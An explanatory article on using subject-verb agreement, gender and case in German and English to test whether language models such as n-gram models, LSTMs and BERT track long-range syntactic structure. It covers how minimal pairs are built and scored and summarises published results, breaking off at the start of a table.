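# Agreement and case marking as a test of whether language models track long-range syntactic dependencies

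## Agreement, case and what the test is meant to show

In many languages, the form of one word must match the number, person, gender or case of another word in the same sentence. Linguists call this agreement. In English, for example, the verb's ending depends on the number of the subject, so we write "the author laughs" but "the authors laugh". Grammar sets no limit on how far apart the two words can be.

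Since about 2016, researchers have used agreement to examine language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict words. Designers do not give standard models rules of grammar. If such a model gives the right verb ending when many words separate the verb from its subject, it may have learned something about sentence structure, beyond which words tend to appear next to each other. The strength of this evidence depends on the language and on how carefully researchers choose the sentences.

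### Agreement, case, government and gender in German

In German, the verb agrees with its subject in number and person. *Der Autor lacht* means "the author laughs", and *die Autoren lachen* means "the authors laugh". \**Der Autor lachen* is ungrammatical, like "the author laugh" in English (linguists mark ungrammatical sentences with an asterisk). The verb also changes with person, as in *ich lache*, "I laugh", and *du lachst*, "you laugh".

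German nouns also have one of three grammatical genders. *Autor* (author) is masculine, *Pflanze* (plant) is feminine and *Kind* (child) is neuter. A noun's form often doesn't show its gender, which becomes visible on the words that agree with the noun, especially the article, as in *der Autor*, *die Pflanze* and *das Kind*.

Case is marking on a noun phrase that shows its role in the clause. The nominative marks the subject, the accusative usually the direct object, the dative the recipient and the genitive the possessor. Because the article carries most of this marking, German can move phrases around without changing who does what:

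- *Der Lehrer kennt den Autor.* (the-NOMINATIVE teacher knows the-ACCUSATIVE author: "The teacher knows the author.")
- *Den Autor kennt der Lehrer.* (the-ACCUSATIVE author knows the-NOMINATIVE teacher: again "The teacher knows the author.")

Some verbs and prepositions require their object to take a particular case, a relation called government. The preposition *mit* (with) requires the dative, so "with the child" is *mit dem Kind*. Government differs from agreement in that *mit* has no dative form of its own for the noun to match. Táboas García and Wanner (2025) note in *Assessing the Agreement Competence of Large Language Models* that one can therefore argue that case is not an agreement feature. They test it anyway because case within the noun phrase involves both relations. In *mit dem kleinen Kind* ("with the small child"), the preposition governs the noun, and the article and adjective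 agree with the noun in case. A model that produces the wrong article may have made an error in either government or agreement.

The definite articles for singular nouns, which Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026), in *Understanding or Memorizing?*, use as their test material, are these:

| | Masculine | Neuter | Feminine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominative | der | das | die |
| Accusative | den | das | die |
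| Dative | dem | dem | der |
| Genitive | des | des | der |

The German definite article has six forms for the twelve combinations of case and gender in the singular. *Der* is the form for the nominative masculine, dative feminine and genitive feminine, and also for the genitive plural of all genders. This sharing of one form among several combinations of case, gender and number is called syncretism, and it means that the article alone often doesn't show a noun's role. In *Der Richterin hilft der Autor*, "the author helps the judge", the first *der* is dative feminine, because *helfen* (help) governs the dative, and the second is nominative masculine. A reader can tell them apart only from the nouns and the verb.

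### Linear and structural distance

Zaczynska, Feldhus and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating German Transformer Language Models with Syntactic Agreement Tests*, include this sentence among their test items:

| Der | Autor | neben | den | Landstrichen | lacht |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the (nominative singular) | author | beside | the (dative plural) | regions | laughs |

In the German sentence *Der Autor neben den Landstrichen lacht* ("The author beside the regions laughs"), the plural noun *Landstrichen* stands right next to the verb, while the singular *Autor* is three words further back. The verb still has to be singular, because *neben den Landstrichen* is a phrase inside the subject that only describes the author. Without it, the sentence is still complete: *Der Autor lacht*. In the sentence's structure, *Autor* is therefore closer to the verb than *Landstrichen* is. *LSTMs Can Learn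 Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better* (Jia, 2019) makes the same point with "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", where "cabinet" is close to the verb in word order but has no direct grammatical tie to it.

A distractor is a noun that could be mistaken for the one that controls agreement. *Landstrichen* is an attractor, the most troublesome kind of distractor, because it stands between the two agreeing words and differs from them in number.

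The distance between a subject and its verb can grow without changing the verb's form. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, extend "the girl thinks" in steps to "the girl you met yesterday through her friends thinks". The verb is still singular, although six words now separate it from "girl" and the last of them, "friends", is plural.

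### What a language model computes

A language model assigns probabilities to words in context. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, introduce the idea with an unfinished sentence that describes the water of Walden Pond as "so beautifully ...", where "blue" or "clear" is a likely next word and "refrigerator" is not. To test agreement, a researcher gives the model *Der Autor neben den Landstrichen* and compares the probabilities it assigns to *lacht* and *lachen*. The model passes if it assigns the higher probability to *lacht*, the correct singular form.

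- An n-gram model is a record of how often short word sequences occur in a body of text. With n = 3 it predicts each word from the two before it, with n = 5 from the four before it.
- An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a neural network that reads from left to right and carries a memory, a list of numbers of fixed length that it updates at every word. It was the standard language model before the transformer.
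- A left-to-right model such as GPT or Llama also predicts each word from the preceding words only. These models are transformers: they keep the earlier words available and compute afresh, for each prediction, how much weight each of them gets.
- A masked model such as BERT is a transformer that predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it.

The n-gram model cannot solve the general problem because it can use the subject to predict the verb only when n is at least k + 2, where k is the number of words between them. In the sentence about the author, k is 3, so a 5-gram model just reaches back to *Autor*. With one more adjective, as in *neben den weiten Landstrichen* ("beside the wide regions"), it no longer does. The model then uses the same four words whether the sentence began with *der Autor* or *die Autoren*, so its probabilities for *lacht* and *lachen* are the same in both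 cases. It will get one sentence right and the other wrong, so it will score 50 percent, which is chance, on a test with equal numbers of singular and plural subjects.

Raising n helps little. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) point out in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* that no fixed n is enough, since the subject can always be longer. Any particular long sequence is also rare. Hardly anyone has written *Autor neben den Landstrichen*, so there is nothing to count. Text generated by n-gram models is coherent for only a few words at a time. For example, Jurafsky and Martin print a sentence from a model with n = 3, built on Jane Austen's novels, that runs "with a smile of associating and now and then I bowed".

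Gulordava and colleagues measured how much each of these two weaknesses matters. Their Italian test used nonsensical sentences with at least three words between the two that must agree. A 5-gram model chose the right form in 52.8 percent of them, slightly less than a rule of always choosing the more frequent form (54.1 percent). An LSTM restricted to five-word windows reached 78 percent, so the short window explains only part of the n-gram model's failure. Much of the rest comes from treating every word as unrelated to every other, which means that the model's counts for one plural noun don't help it with another.

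### The inference and its rivals

LSTMs and transformers have no such fixed limit of a few words, so whether they get agreement right is an empirical question. *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) explains that the model has to register the subject's number, retain it across the intervening words, and identify which noun belongs to which verb. The correct form depends on a noun that can be identified only from the sentence's structure. If no simpler cue in the test sentences leads to the same answer, a model that keeps choosing correctly must represent some of that structure. Linzen and colleagues wrote cautiously that success would indicate that a network can "approximate or even faithfully implement" syntactic structure.

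The most important condition is that simpler cues cannot give the right answer, and ordinary text does not meet it. Linzen and colleagues trained a network on only the nouns of each Wikipedia sentence, in order, and it predicted the number of the verb correctly about 95 percent of the time. Most subjects are close to their verbs, so a high average score on natural sentences is weak evidence that a model tracks syntactic structure. Researchers therefore use sentences with attractors, where the rule "agree with the most recent noun" gives the wrong answer.

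Attractors do not rule out a model that relies on the first noun. Such a model would get the sentence about the author right, because the first noun there is the subject. Linzen and Baroni (2020), in *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning*, report evidence that LSTMs give undue weight to the first noun of a sentence even when it is not the subject of the verb. A model with this shortcut would fail on a sentence such as *Die Vertreter sagten, dass das Kind trinkt* ("The representatives said that the child drinks"), because the first noun is plural and the verb has to be singular. But a model that relies on the nearest noun would still get this sentence right. A test therefore needs both types of sentence, and a model has to pass both.

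A model can also seem to know grammar by relying on word frequency. Only 32 percent of the subjects in Linzen and colleagues' corpus were plural, so a program that always answered "singular" would score 68 percent. Using equal numbers of singular and plural items removes that advantage. A subtler possibility is that models handle agreement well only for nouns that are very common in their training data. *Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models* (2020) tested this by inserting one noun at a time into fixed sentence frames and averaging the model's performance over 500 minimal pairs (pairs of sentences that differ in a single word form, where only one is grammatical). A noun's frequency did not predict how well the model handled it.

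Meaning is harder to rule out as a cue. A model that knows authors laugh and regions do not could pair *Autor* with *lacht* without grasping the phrase in between. Gulordava and colleagues raise this objection about "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark". One answer is to choose a distractor that fits the verb equally well, as Mueller, Nicolai and colleagues (2020) do in *Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Evaluation of Word Prediction Models* with *Der Lehrer neben den Ministern lacht* ("The teacher next to the ministers laughs"). Gulordava and colleagues went further and used nonce sentences, which are meant to be grammatical but meaningless. They replaced every content word with a random word of the same grammatical form, which produced strings like "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". But "stays" does not normally take an object, so some of these sentences break a different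 rule of English, and a model's errors on them may partly reflect that.

Nonce sentences also address the concern that a model is repeating phrases from its training text, since nobody has written them before. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) removes another source of help by replacing the subject with an invented noun, "wug" or "wugs", and placing attractors between it and the verb. Mueller and colleagues argue that their constructed sentences rule out memorisation. That seems right for whole phrases, but it is less clear for looser associations between a type of context and a word form, which Drechsel and colleagues suspect in the case of German articles. Knowing German requires some memorising anyway, because speakers have to learn the gender of many nouns by heart.

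Even a perfect score on these items doesn't show how much structure the model represents. For *Der Autor neben den Landstrichen lacht*, it only has to store "singular" until a verb arrives. *Der Autor, den die Vertreter kennen, lacht* ("The author whom the representatives know laughs") demands more, because the model needs a plural verb for the representatives and then a singular one for the author. It therefore has to keep two subjects apart and return to the earlier one. Failures are also hard to interpret, since human speakers make attraction errors too.

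### Why English gives a narrower test

English has lost most of its inflection. "The" never changes, adjectives do not agree with their nouns, and only pronouns show case ("he", "him"). Apart from "was" and "were", verbs show number only in the present tense, so "ate" is used with both singular and plural subjects. What remains is mostly a choice between two verb forms. When Gulordava and colleagues searched annotated texts automatically for patterns of long-distance number agreement, they found 2 in English, 8 in Italian, 18 in Hebrew and 21 in Russian.

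In German, researchers can test person, gender and case as well as number, and can test articles, adjectives and pronouns as well as verbs. The errors are also more informative, because they can separate mistakes in gender from mistakes in case, while an English verb test cannot separate two kinds of mistake in this way. After *mit*, the correct phrase is *mit dem Kind*. If a model favours \**mit der Kind*, the article is dative but has the wrong gender, whereas in \**mit das Kind* the gender is right and the case is wrong.

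A German article comes before its noun, so a left-to-right model cannot determine from *mit* alone whether *dem Kind* or *der Richterin* will follow, and both are correct. Drechsel and colleagues therefore gave the left-to-right models in their study an additional component that uses the words on both sides of the article.

Rich inflection also reintroduces a shortcut. In *neben den Landstrichen*, the article and the noun ending mark the phrase as dative, while a German subject is nominative. A model could therefore rule out the attractor by its case marking and agree with the nearest nominative noun, without analysing the phrase. Mueller and colleagues suggest case marking on articles as one possible reason why their German LSTMs outscored those for the other four languages they tested. They also cite an experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues in which adding artificial case markers to English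 improved an LSTM's verb agreement. So an attractor in a German prepositional phrase is probably easier for a model to handle than its English counterpart. A harder German item needs a distractor that is also a subject, as in *Die Vertreter sagten, dass der Autor, den die Architekten kennen, lacht* ("The representatives said that the author whom the architects know laughs"). The first noun and the noun nearest the verb are both plural and nominative, but the verb is singular.

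## How a test item is built and scored

A model that guesses gets about half of all minimal pairs right, so a test needs many pairs for its score to mean much. The researcher also has to decide which of the model's probabilities to compare, and this choice can change which of two models scores higher.

### Where the sentences come from

Zaczynska and colleagues wrote small grammars, each a list of sentence patterns with the words allowed in every slot. One of them combines the article *die* with two nouns and two verbs to generate four sentences, including *Die Autoren lachen* and *Die Richterinnen reden* ("The judges talk"). They produced 13,002 sentences covering 14 constructions from 88 words in 171 forms. This method lets the researcher fully control the subject, the distractor and the number of each. However, the largest sets contain 2,160 sentences that share a few nouns and verbs,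 so they are much weaker evidence than 2,160 unrelated sentences.

Templates work in a similar way, with fixed sentence frames and a larger vocabulary. The best-known example is BLiMP, an English collection with 1,000 pairs for each of 67 patterns. A larger vocabulary matters because a model can get one verb right and another wrong in the same frame. *Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Evaluation of Transformers via Treebank Querying* (Gallagher, 2025) cites work by Newman and colleagues in which a model chose the right form of the most likely verb but the wrong form of a less likely one.

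A third source is the treebank, a collection of real sentences annotated with the grammatical features of each word and the relations between words. Gallagher's program finds sentences with a given construction, then looks for another form of the target word (the word being tested) that differs in one feature. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) used re-inflected treebank sentences to build tests for 101 languages. Real sentences vary far more in wording and length than generated ones, but they may have been in the model's training data, and their meaning can reveal the correct form. The changed form may also be correct. For example, *Sie liest das Buch* means "she reads the book" and *Sie lesen das Buch* means "they read the book", so both sentences are grammatical. Someone who knows the language has to check for such cases.

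Gallagher also uses a milder kind of nonce sentence, made by replacing the verb in a real sentence with one from elsewhere, as in "Our refrigerator debates in the kitchen" versus "Our refrigerator debate in the kitchen". Models tended to do worse on these than on plausible sentences, but still did well in most cases. Gallagher warns against reading the drop as a failure to learn the rule, because an odd meaning and a grammatical error may interact in the model's probabilities. A model that still assigns the correct form a higher probability is at least tracking the feature.

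### Scoring by target word and by sentence

The simplest rule compares the two forms at the target word. For the pair *Das Kind trinkt* and \**Das Kind trinken*, a left-to-right model passes if

P(*trinkt* | *Das Kind*) > P(*trinken* | *Das Kind*)

where the bar means "given the preceding words". Accuracy is the share of pairs that pass. To measure how strong the preference is, researchers often convert probabilities into surprisal, −log₂ P, which rises by one bit each time the probability halves.

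The alternative is to compare the probabilities of the two whole sentences. A left-to-right model supplies these through the chain rule, which multiplies the probability of each word given all the words before it:

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

A masked model has no such chain, because it predicts each word from both sides. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, therefore make one copy of the sentence for every word, hide a different word in each copy, and add up the log probabilities of the hidden words. The sum is the pseudo-log-likelihood:

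PLL(w₁ … wₙ) = log P(w₁ | all other words) + … + log P(wₙ | all other words)

*Transparency at the Source* (2023) notes that a sentence's probability cannot be decomposed into the probabilities of its masked words. The sum is called "pseudo" because it is a substitute for that probability.

The probabilities in this table are invented to show how the rules work:

| Word scored | Left-to-right model, *trinkt* | Left-to-right model, *trinken* | Masked model, *trinkt* | Masked model, *trinken* |
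|---|---|---|---|---|
| Das | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Kind | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| trinkt / trinken | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| . | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Product | 0.0000002 | 0.000000025 | 0.00009 | 0.0000006 |

At the target word, the left-to-right model gives *trinkt* four times the probability of the wrong verb, a difference of two bits. For the whole sentence the ratio is 8. *Das* and *Kind* come before the verb, so their probabilities are the same in both sentences, and the extra factor of 2 comes from the full stop. In the masked model, the wrong verb also lowers the score of every other word, because the model uses the verb to predict them. The pseudo-log-likelihoods are −9.3 and −14.3 (in natural logarithms), a factor of about 150.

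Gallagher objects to whole-sentence scores because they include words after the verb, like that full stop. In "he take shelter under the roof", the model has to predict "shelter", "under" and "roof" after the error. Nobody knows how much the error disturbs those predictions, and "roof" has no bearing on whether "take" is right. Jumelet and colleagues still score whole sentences because the same rule then works whether the verb comes before or after its subject. This argument is strong for German, as the next examples show.

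### When the deciding word comes later

A German article precedes its noun, so comparing P(*dem* | *mit*) with P(*der* | *mit*) in a left-to-right model shows only which article is more common after *mit*. The error in \**mit der Kind* appears only at the noun, so the test has to compare P(*Kind* | *mit dem*) with P(*Kind* | *mit der*), or compare the two whole sentences. Measuring at the noun has the advantage of excluding the frequencies of *dem* and *der* from the comparison. A masked model avoids the problem because its input includes *Kind* when it predicts the article.

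The same difficulty arises with verbs that precede their subjects. In *Diese Romane empfahl der Autor* ("The author recommended these novels"), the singular subject comes last, so a left-to-right model has no evidence at the verb that the plural, *empfahlen*, will be wrong.

German subordinate clauses cause a less obvious problem because they put the verb at the end, and the plural form of a verb is usually also its infinitive. After *Ich glaube, dass er das Buch* ("I believe that he ... the book"), the correct form is *liest*, but *lesen* is also possible if *muss* follows: *dass er das Buch lesen muss* ("that he must read the book"). Gallagher calls this next-token recovery bias. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model gives *liest* a probability of 0.10 and *lesen* 0.15. Scored on the target word alone, it fails, although it has made no mistake. Scoring the next token as well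 can correct this. If the model gives a full stop a probability of 0.6 after *liest* and 0.01 after *lesen*, the products are 0.06 and 0.0015, and it passes clearly.

### Masked models that can see the answer

For masked models, the most direct method is to hide only the target word and compare the two candidate forms. Zaczynska and colleagues say that Goldberg (2019) used this method for English. For German, they instead gave the model each whole sentence with nothing hidden and averaged the negative log probability it assigned to the words in the sentence. They treated the sentence with the lower average as the preferred one.

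Because the model can see the word it has to predict, a high probability for *lachen* may show only that *lachen* is in the input. Zaczynska and colleagues argue that such leakage "is not a problem because we compare two whole sequences". That argument works if the model copies both forms equally well. If one form is easier to copy, perhaps because it is more common, the comparison also measures that difference, which may be much larger than the effect of agreement.

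An experiment in *Learning from Context* (Wald, 2026) suggests how strong copying can be in another kind of model, the diffusion language model, which starts from noise in every position and refines all positions together. One version received as input the noisy content of the position it was predicting. When that content pointed to the correct verb, the model favoured the correct form in 97 to 100 percent of cases, depending on how much noise remained. When the content pointed to the wrong verb, this fell to between 0 and about 3 percent, and when it pointed to neither, it was about 50 percent. This version was almost entirely copying, but the German models learned by predicting hidden words and may copy less, so the result doesn't invalidate their scores. It is still a reason to prefer pseudo-log-likelihood, which is safer because it hides each word in turn.

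### Words split into pieces

Transformers split rarer words into sub-words, and the two forms in a pair may be split differently. In an example from Zaczynska and colleagues, *lachen* becomes *lach* and *en*. If *lacht* remains whole, the model has to make two predictions for *lachen* and only one for *lacht*.

The test cannot work when the pieces of one form begin with the whole of the other. In Gallagher's example, "jogs" is split into "jog" and "s", so its probability is that of "jog" multiplied by that of "s" after "jog". Since no probability exceeds 1, "jogs" can never score higher than "jog". Scoring the whole sentence reduces this problem, because the score then also depends on how likely the next word is after each form. But Jumelet and colleagues scored whole sentences and still found that models were more likely to err when the correct form had more pieces than the incorrect one.

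Pseudo-log-likelihood has the opposite fault, giving too high a score to words that are split into several pieces. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, give the example of "souvenir", which BERT splits into "so", "uven" and "ir". Each piece is easy to guess when the other two are visible, so the whole word gets a high score even where it is unexpected. For the German pair, this would favour *lachen* whether or not it is correct.

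Kauf and Ivanova tested two corrections. The first hides the piece being scored and all later pieces of the same word, so the model predicts the word piece by piece from left to right. The second hides the entire word for every piece scored, which penalises long words too heavily. The first correction gave the best BLiMP score for all four models they tested, raising RoBERTa base (a relative of BERT) from 85.4 to 86.7 percent. The gains are small, but the choice of rule can reverse a ranking. The large version of BERT scores higher than the smaller one under the first correction, 85.0 to 84.7 percent, but lower under the second, 82.6 to 83.1 percent.

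Kauf and Ivanova caution that their English results may not carry over to languages that build words from many pieces. A later variant, in *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025), hides a fixed number of consecutive pieces regardless of where words end. That study tried hiding one piece and six pieces and reported the better result for each task, which tends to slightly overstate the model's performance.

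The older solution was to discard awkward pairs. Goldberg dropped pairs in which a candidate form was split into several pieces, and Zaczynska and colleagues dropped pairs whose two forms had different numbers of pieces. This makes the comparison fairer but probably makes the test easier, because the words that split are mostly rare.

### Baselines and paired designs

A well-scored test may still be too easy, and an n-gram baseline is a simple way to check. If a 5-gram model, which uses only the four preceding words, does well, the items do not require longer context. Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020) designed most of the 34 English test suites in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* so that a 5-gram model could not beat chance, and the 5-gram models they trained never scored appreciably above it.

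Researchers can also cut or scramble the context of a stronger model. In Wald's example, "The chef mixed the dough and put it in the oven", a model predicts "oven" from all the preceding words, then from "put it in the" alone, and then with the earlier words shuffled. Shuffling gives a cleaner comparison because shortening the context can change the probabilities for reasons unrelated to grammar. In real English text, keeping the older words in their original order instead of shuffling them roughly doubled the probability of the next word (as a geometric average) when the last four tokens stayed in place, but raised it by only about 19 percent when the last sixteen did. Most of the benefit of word order in ordinary text therefore comes from nearby words.

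A model that always gives *lacht* a higher probability than *lachen* passes every item with a singular subject. Paired designs detect this bias by changing only the subject, from *der Autor* to *die Autoren*, which should reverse the model's preference. If an item counts as correct only when the model gets both versions right, this model scores zero, while random guessing scores 25 percent.

Hu and colleagues use this logic throughout their test suites, now known as SyntaxGym. Most items have four versions, and the model has to satisfy several inequalities at once. One item starts from the sentence "I know that our uncle grabbed the food in front of the guests". Replacing "that" with "what" should make "the food" more surprising, because "what" is already the object of "grabbed". Without "the food", the phrase "in front of the guests" should be less surprising with "what" than with "that".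 Each comparison uses the same words in different contexts, so their frequency cancels out.

*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) points out two weaknesses in these suites. They contain only about 20 to 40 items per pattern, too few to detect small differences. In some of the object items, the sentence is not yet ungrammatical at the point of measurement, which is the same problem as with *lesen muss*.

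Wald's tests of diffusion models show what a paired design can reveal. The test changed "key" to "keys" in sentences such as "The key near the cabinets is still here" without changing anything else, including the noisy trace of "is" at the verb. The version with access to this trace had scored up to 100 percent on the original sentences but scored almost zero on the pairs, because it kept choosing "is". A second version had no access to the position it was predicting. At the latest stage tested, it got 84 percent of the original sentences and 68 percent of the pairs right. It succeeded on more than 95 percent of pairs with one intervening noun and the verb four positions after the subject, but on only about 20 percent with two nouns and a distance of seventeen. Wald also varied the wording, so distance alone may not explain the whole decline.

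### Asking the model for a judgement

All of these rules require access to the model's probabilities. Many companies do not release them for their current chat models, so researchers have to ask the model which of two sentences is correct. Researchers disagree on whether the answers measure the same thing, and Jumelet and colleagues summarise three positions. Dentella and colleagues (2023) questioned GPT-3 in this way and found its grammatical abilities lacking. Hu and colleagues (2024) replied that comparing probabilities may give better results. Song and colleagues (2025) found that how well models answer such questions depends strongly on their size, and that asking works better than comparing probabilities for larger models.

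According to *Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026), Hu and Levy (2023) found that a model's stated judgements diverge from its probabilities, and that the gap grows as the question moves away from next-word prediction. This supports scoring items by probability rather than by stated judgement. When asked to choose between two sentences, a model may also favour whichever comes first or second. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) therefore presents every pair in both orders and reports how often the answer stays the same. Without this check, a score near 50 percent could come from a model that ignores the sentences.

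One objection to using probabilities is that they reflect much besides grammar. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) compares surprisal to a disgusted face at dinner, which could be caused by too much salt or too much oregano. Rare words and odd meanings raise surprisal just as errors do. This is a serious objection to judging a single sentence by its probability. It has less force against agreement pairs, whose sentences are nearly identical except for the form of one word, and a paired design also removes the effect of that form's frequency.

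For unusual material, asking a model directly can work better than comparing probabilities. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) tested whether models understand emphasis marked by bold or italic type. Probabilities gave above-chance results for models of every size, but direct questions worked much better for some larger models. The paper suggests that this is because models seldom produce such emphasis unprompted, so its low probability obscures the comparison. Ordinary agreement sentences do not have this problem, though nonce sentences may.

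When a chat model's probabilities are hidden, a low score on direct questions is weak evidence that it lacks the grammar, since the same model might pass a test based on its probabilities. A high score that holds when the options are presented in either order is stronger evidence that it has the grammar. But that score measures the ability to recognise an error when asked, so researchers should not compare it directly with the probability-based scores of older models.

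## Verb agreement across intervening nouns, in English and German

The first large agreement tests used English verbs and LSTMs. Between 2016 and 2019 the conclusions changed with almost every new study, as researchers tried better models and then harder sentences. Tests in German followed in 2020, and German models did well on most of them, with one large failure whose cause is still unclear.

### English sentences from Wikipedia

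Linzen and colleagues collected about 1.35 million Wikipedia sentences with a present-tense verb and trained a small LSTM on 9 percent of them. The network read each sentence up to the verb and was trained only to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. It was wrong in 0.83 percent of the test sentences. Because most sentences are easy, Linzen and colleagues then sorted the test sentences by what stood between the subject and the verb.

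When no noun intervened, accuracy hardly fell as the distance between subject and verb grew to 15 words. Intervening nouns mattered much more. When the last noun before the verb had the same number as the subject, the error rate was 0.7 percent for singular subjects and 1.4 percent for plural ones. When that noun differed in number, making it an attractor, the rates were 6.5 and 5.4 percent. With four attractors the network's error rate was 17.6 percent, while a network given only the nouns had an error rate of up to 84 percent. The full network must therefore have used other words, such as prepositions and "that", to identify the subject.

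Relative clauses made the task harder still. Among sentences with exactly one attractor, the error rate was 3.2 percent without a relative clause and 9.9 percent with one. It rose to 25 percent when the clause had no introductory word, as in "The landmarks this article lists here are ...".

These results come from a network trained on this task. A language model gets no such training, so Linzen and colleagues also trained an LSTM of the same size to predict the next word. It made eight times as many errors (6.78 percent) and did worse than chance on the sentences with the most attractors. A much larger LSTM from Google, with about a billion parameters, did only slightly better, choosing the wrong verb in 28.5 percent of sentences with one attractor, against 32.6 percent for the small model on the same sentences. Linzen and colleagues concluded that an LSTM can learn agreement if it is trained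 on agreement, but that training it to predict words is not enough.

Gulordava and colleagues overturned the second half of that conclusion. They trained LSTMs as ordinary language models on 90 million words of Wikipedia, trying 68 combinations of settings per language and keeping the best. They tested their English model on the 2016 sentences that were not in its training data. It did far better than the Google model and came close to the network that had been trained directly on number. The earlier failure was therefore due to the particular language models, not to word prediction in general. They credited careful tuning but did not establish which difference in training caused the improvement.

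Their own test was more demanding because it included nonce sentences. They took real sentences with at least three words between the two agreeing words and made nine meaningless variants of each.

| Language | Real sentences | LSTM accuracy, real | LSTM accuracy, nonce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 119 | 92.1% | 85.5% |
| English | 41 | 81.0% | 74.1% |
| Hebrew | 373 | 94.7% | 80.8% |
| Russian | 442 | 96.1% | 88.8% |

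Accuracy was 7 to 14 points lower on nonsense sentences, where meaning and familiar word combinations could not help, but it stayed far above chance. The English figures are the least reliable because they rest on 41 sentences and two constructions. In one construction, a pair of verbs joined by "and" or "or", the model did better on nonsense (82.5 percent) than on real sentences (67.5 percent), probably because some of the real sentences are ambiguous. In "if you have any questions or needs", for example, "needs" can be read as a noun. In the other, a clause separates the subject from its verb, and accuracy fell from 89.6 percent on real sentences to 68.7 percent on nonsense. That drop is more worrying because this construction most requires a grasp of structure.

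### Constructed sentences

Difficult sentences are rare in ordinary text, and researchers cannot control what else they contain. For *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, Marvin and Linzen (2018) therefore generated about 350,000 English sentence pairs from templates. They trained an LSTM on the same 90 million words and with the same settings as Gulordava's group, so any difference in the results most likely comes from the test itself. The table compares their LSTM's accuracy with that of BERT, which was tested a year later.

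| Construction | Example | LSTM | BERT (base) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sentence | The author laughs | 94% | 100% |
| Clause after another verb | The bankers knew the officer smiles | 99% | 83% |
| Short coordination | The senator smiles and laughs | 90% | 89% |
| Long coordination | The manager writes in a journal every day and likes ... | 61% | 98% |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The farmer near the parents smiles | 57% | 85% |
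| Across a subject relative clause | The officers that love the skater smile | 56% | 84% |
| Across an object relative clause | The farmer that the parents love swims | 50% | 89% |
| Inside an object relative clause | The farmer that the parents love swims | 84% | 95% |

(In a subject relative clause, the noun it describes is the subject of the clause: the officers love the skater. In an object relative clause, that noun is the object: the parents love the farmer.)

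The LSTM did well when the subject was next to the verb, but was close to guessing whenever a noun came between them. People scored between 82 and 88 percent on the same long-range items. The LSTM's 50 percent on object relative clauses averages very different results. It was right 83 percent of the time when both nouns were singular, but only 18 percent when the subject was plural and the noun in the clause was singular, as in "The authors that the minister likes laugh". With two plural nouns it was right half the time, although a model that followed the nearest noun would have got all of these right. The LSTM seems to have favoured verbs that agreed with the nearer noun, and also singular verbs in general.

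The LSTM's accuracy also depended on the verb. Even in the simplest sentences, it got "is" and "are" right every time but "swims" only 60 percent of the time. A model with a fully abstract agreement rule would not vary by verb in this way. Marvin and Linzen suggest that their scores are lower than the 81 and 74 percent from 2018 because their sentences are harder than those in a small treebank. They also trained the LSTM to label each word's grammatical category while it learned to predict words. This raised accuracy to 81 percent on long coordination and 69 percent on prepositional phrases, but only to 57 percent on object relative clauses.

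Part of the weakness may come from leaving the first word of each test sentence in lower case. Mueller and colleagues later tested English LSTMs on sentences of this kind, and when they capitalised the first word, accuracy rose from 63 to 81 percent across a prepositional phrase and from 60 to 84 percent across a subject relative clause. They cite an explanation by Hao (2020) that "The" with a capital letter occurs almost only at the start of a sentence, so the noun after it is usually the subject. The low scores therefore understate what LSTMs could do with normal text. But the capital letter also gives the model a shortcut, because it points to the first noun, which is the correct subject in these constructions. Accuracy on object relative clauses improved less, from 55 to 64 percent.

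### BERT

*Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities* (Goldberg, 2019) tested BERT on all three test sets by hiding the verb and comparing BERT's scores for the singular and plural forms. Goldberg expected BERT to fail because, unlike an LSTM, it doesn't process words in order and gets their order only from a position label attached to each word. Tran and colleagues had also found in 2018 that transformers did worse than LSTMs on the Wikipedia sentences.

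On the Wikipedia sentences, BERT's accuracy was 97 percent with one attractor and 96 or 97 percent with four, so additional attractors had practically no effect. On the English nonce sentences, the smaller version of BERT scored 83 percent, against 74 percent for the 2018 LSTM. The previous table shows BERT's results on the constructed sentences, where the largest gains are in the constructions that the LSTM had failed on. These results made it hard to argue that a network that learns only by predicting words must fail at long-range agreement.

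It is harder to say how much of the gain comes from the transformer design, because BERT was trained on a larger and different body of text, and Goldberg had to drop the pairs whose verbs were not single words in its vocabulary. BERT's input also includes the text after the verb. Mueller and colleagues point out that in "the farmers that the lawyer likes smile.", the full stop may help a masked model identify the hidden verb as the main clause's, which agrees with "farmers". BERT was less accurate than the LSTM in two constructions, the clause after another verb (83 against 99 percent) and, marginally, short coordinations (89 against 90 percent). Goldberg attributes the LSTM's high scores there to overfitting to those sentence types. The larger version of BERT was often slightly worse than the smaller one, so model size did not explain the improvement.

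### German LSTMs and multilingual BERT

Mueller and colleagues translated the verb tests into French, German, Hebrew and Russian and named the collection CLAMS. For each language they trained five LSTMs on about 80 million words of Wikipedia and averaged the results. They also tested multilingual BERT, a single model trained on text in many languages, by hiding the verb, as Goldberg had done.

| Construction | German example | English LSTM | German LSTM | Multilingual BERT, German |
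|---|---|---|---|---|
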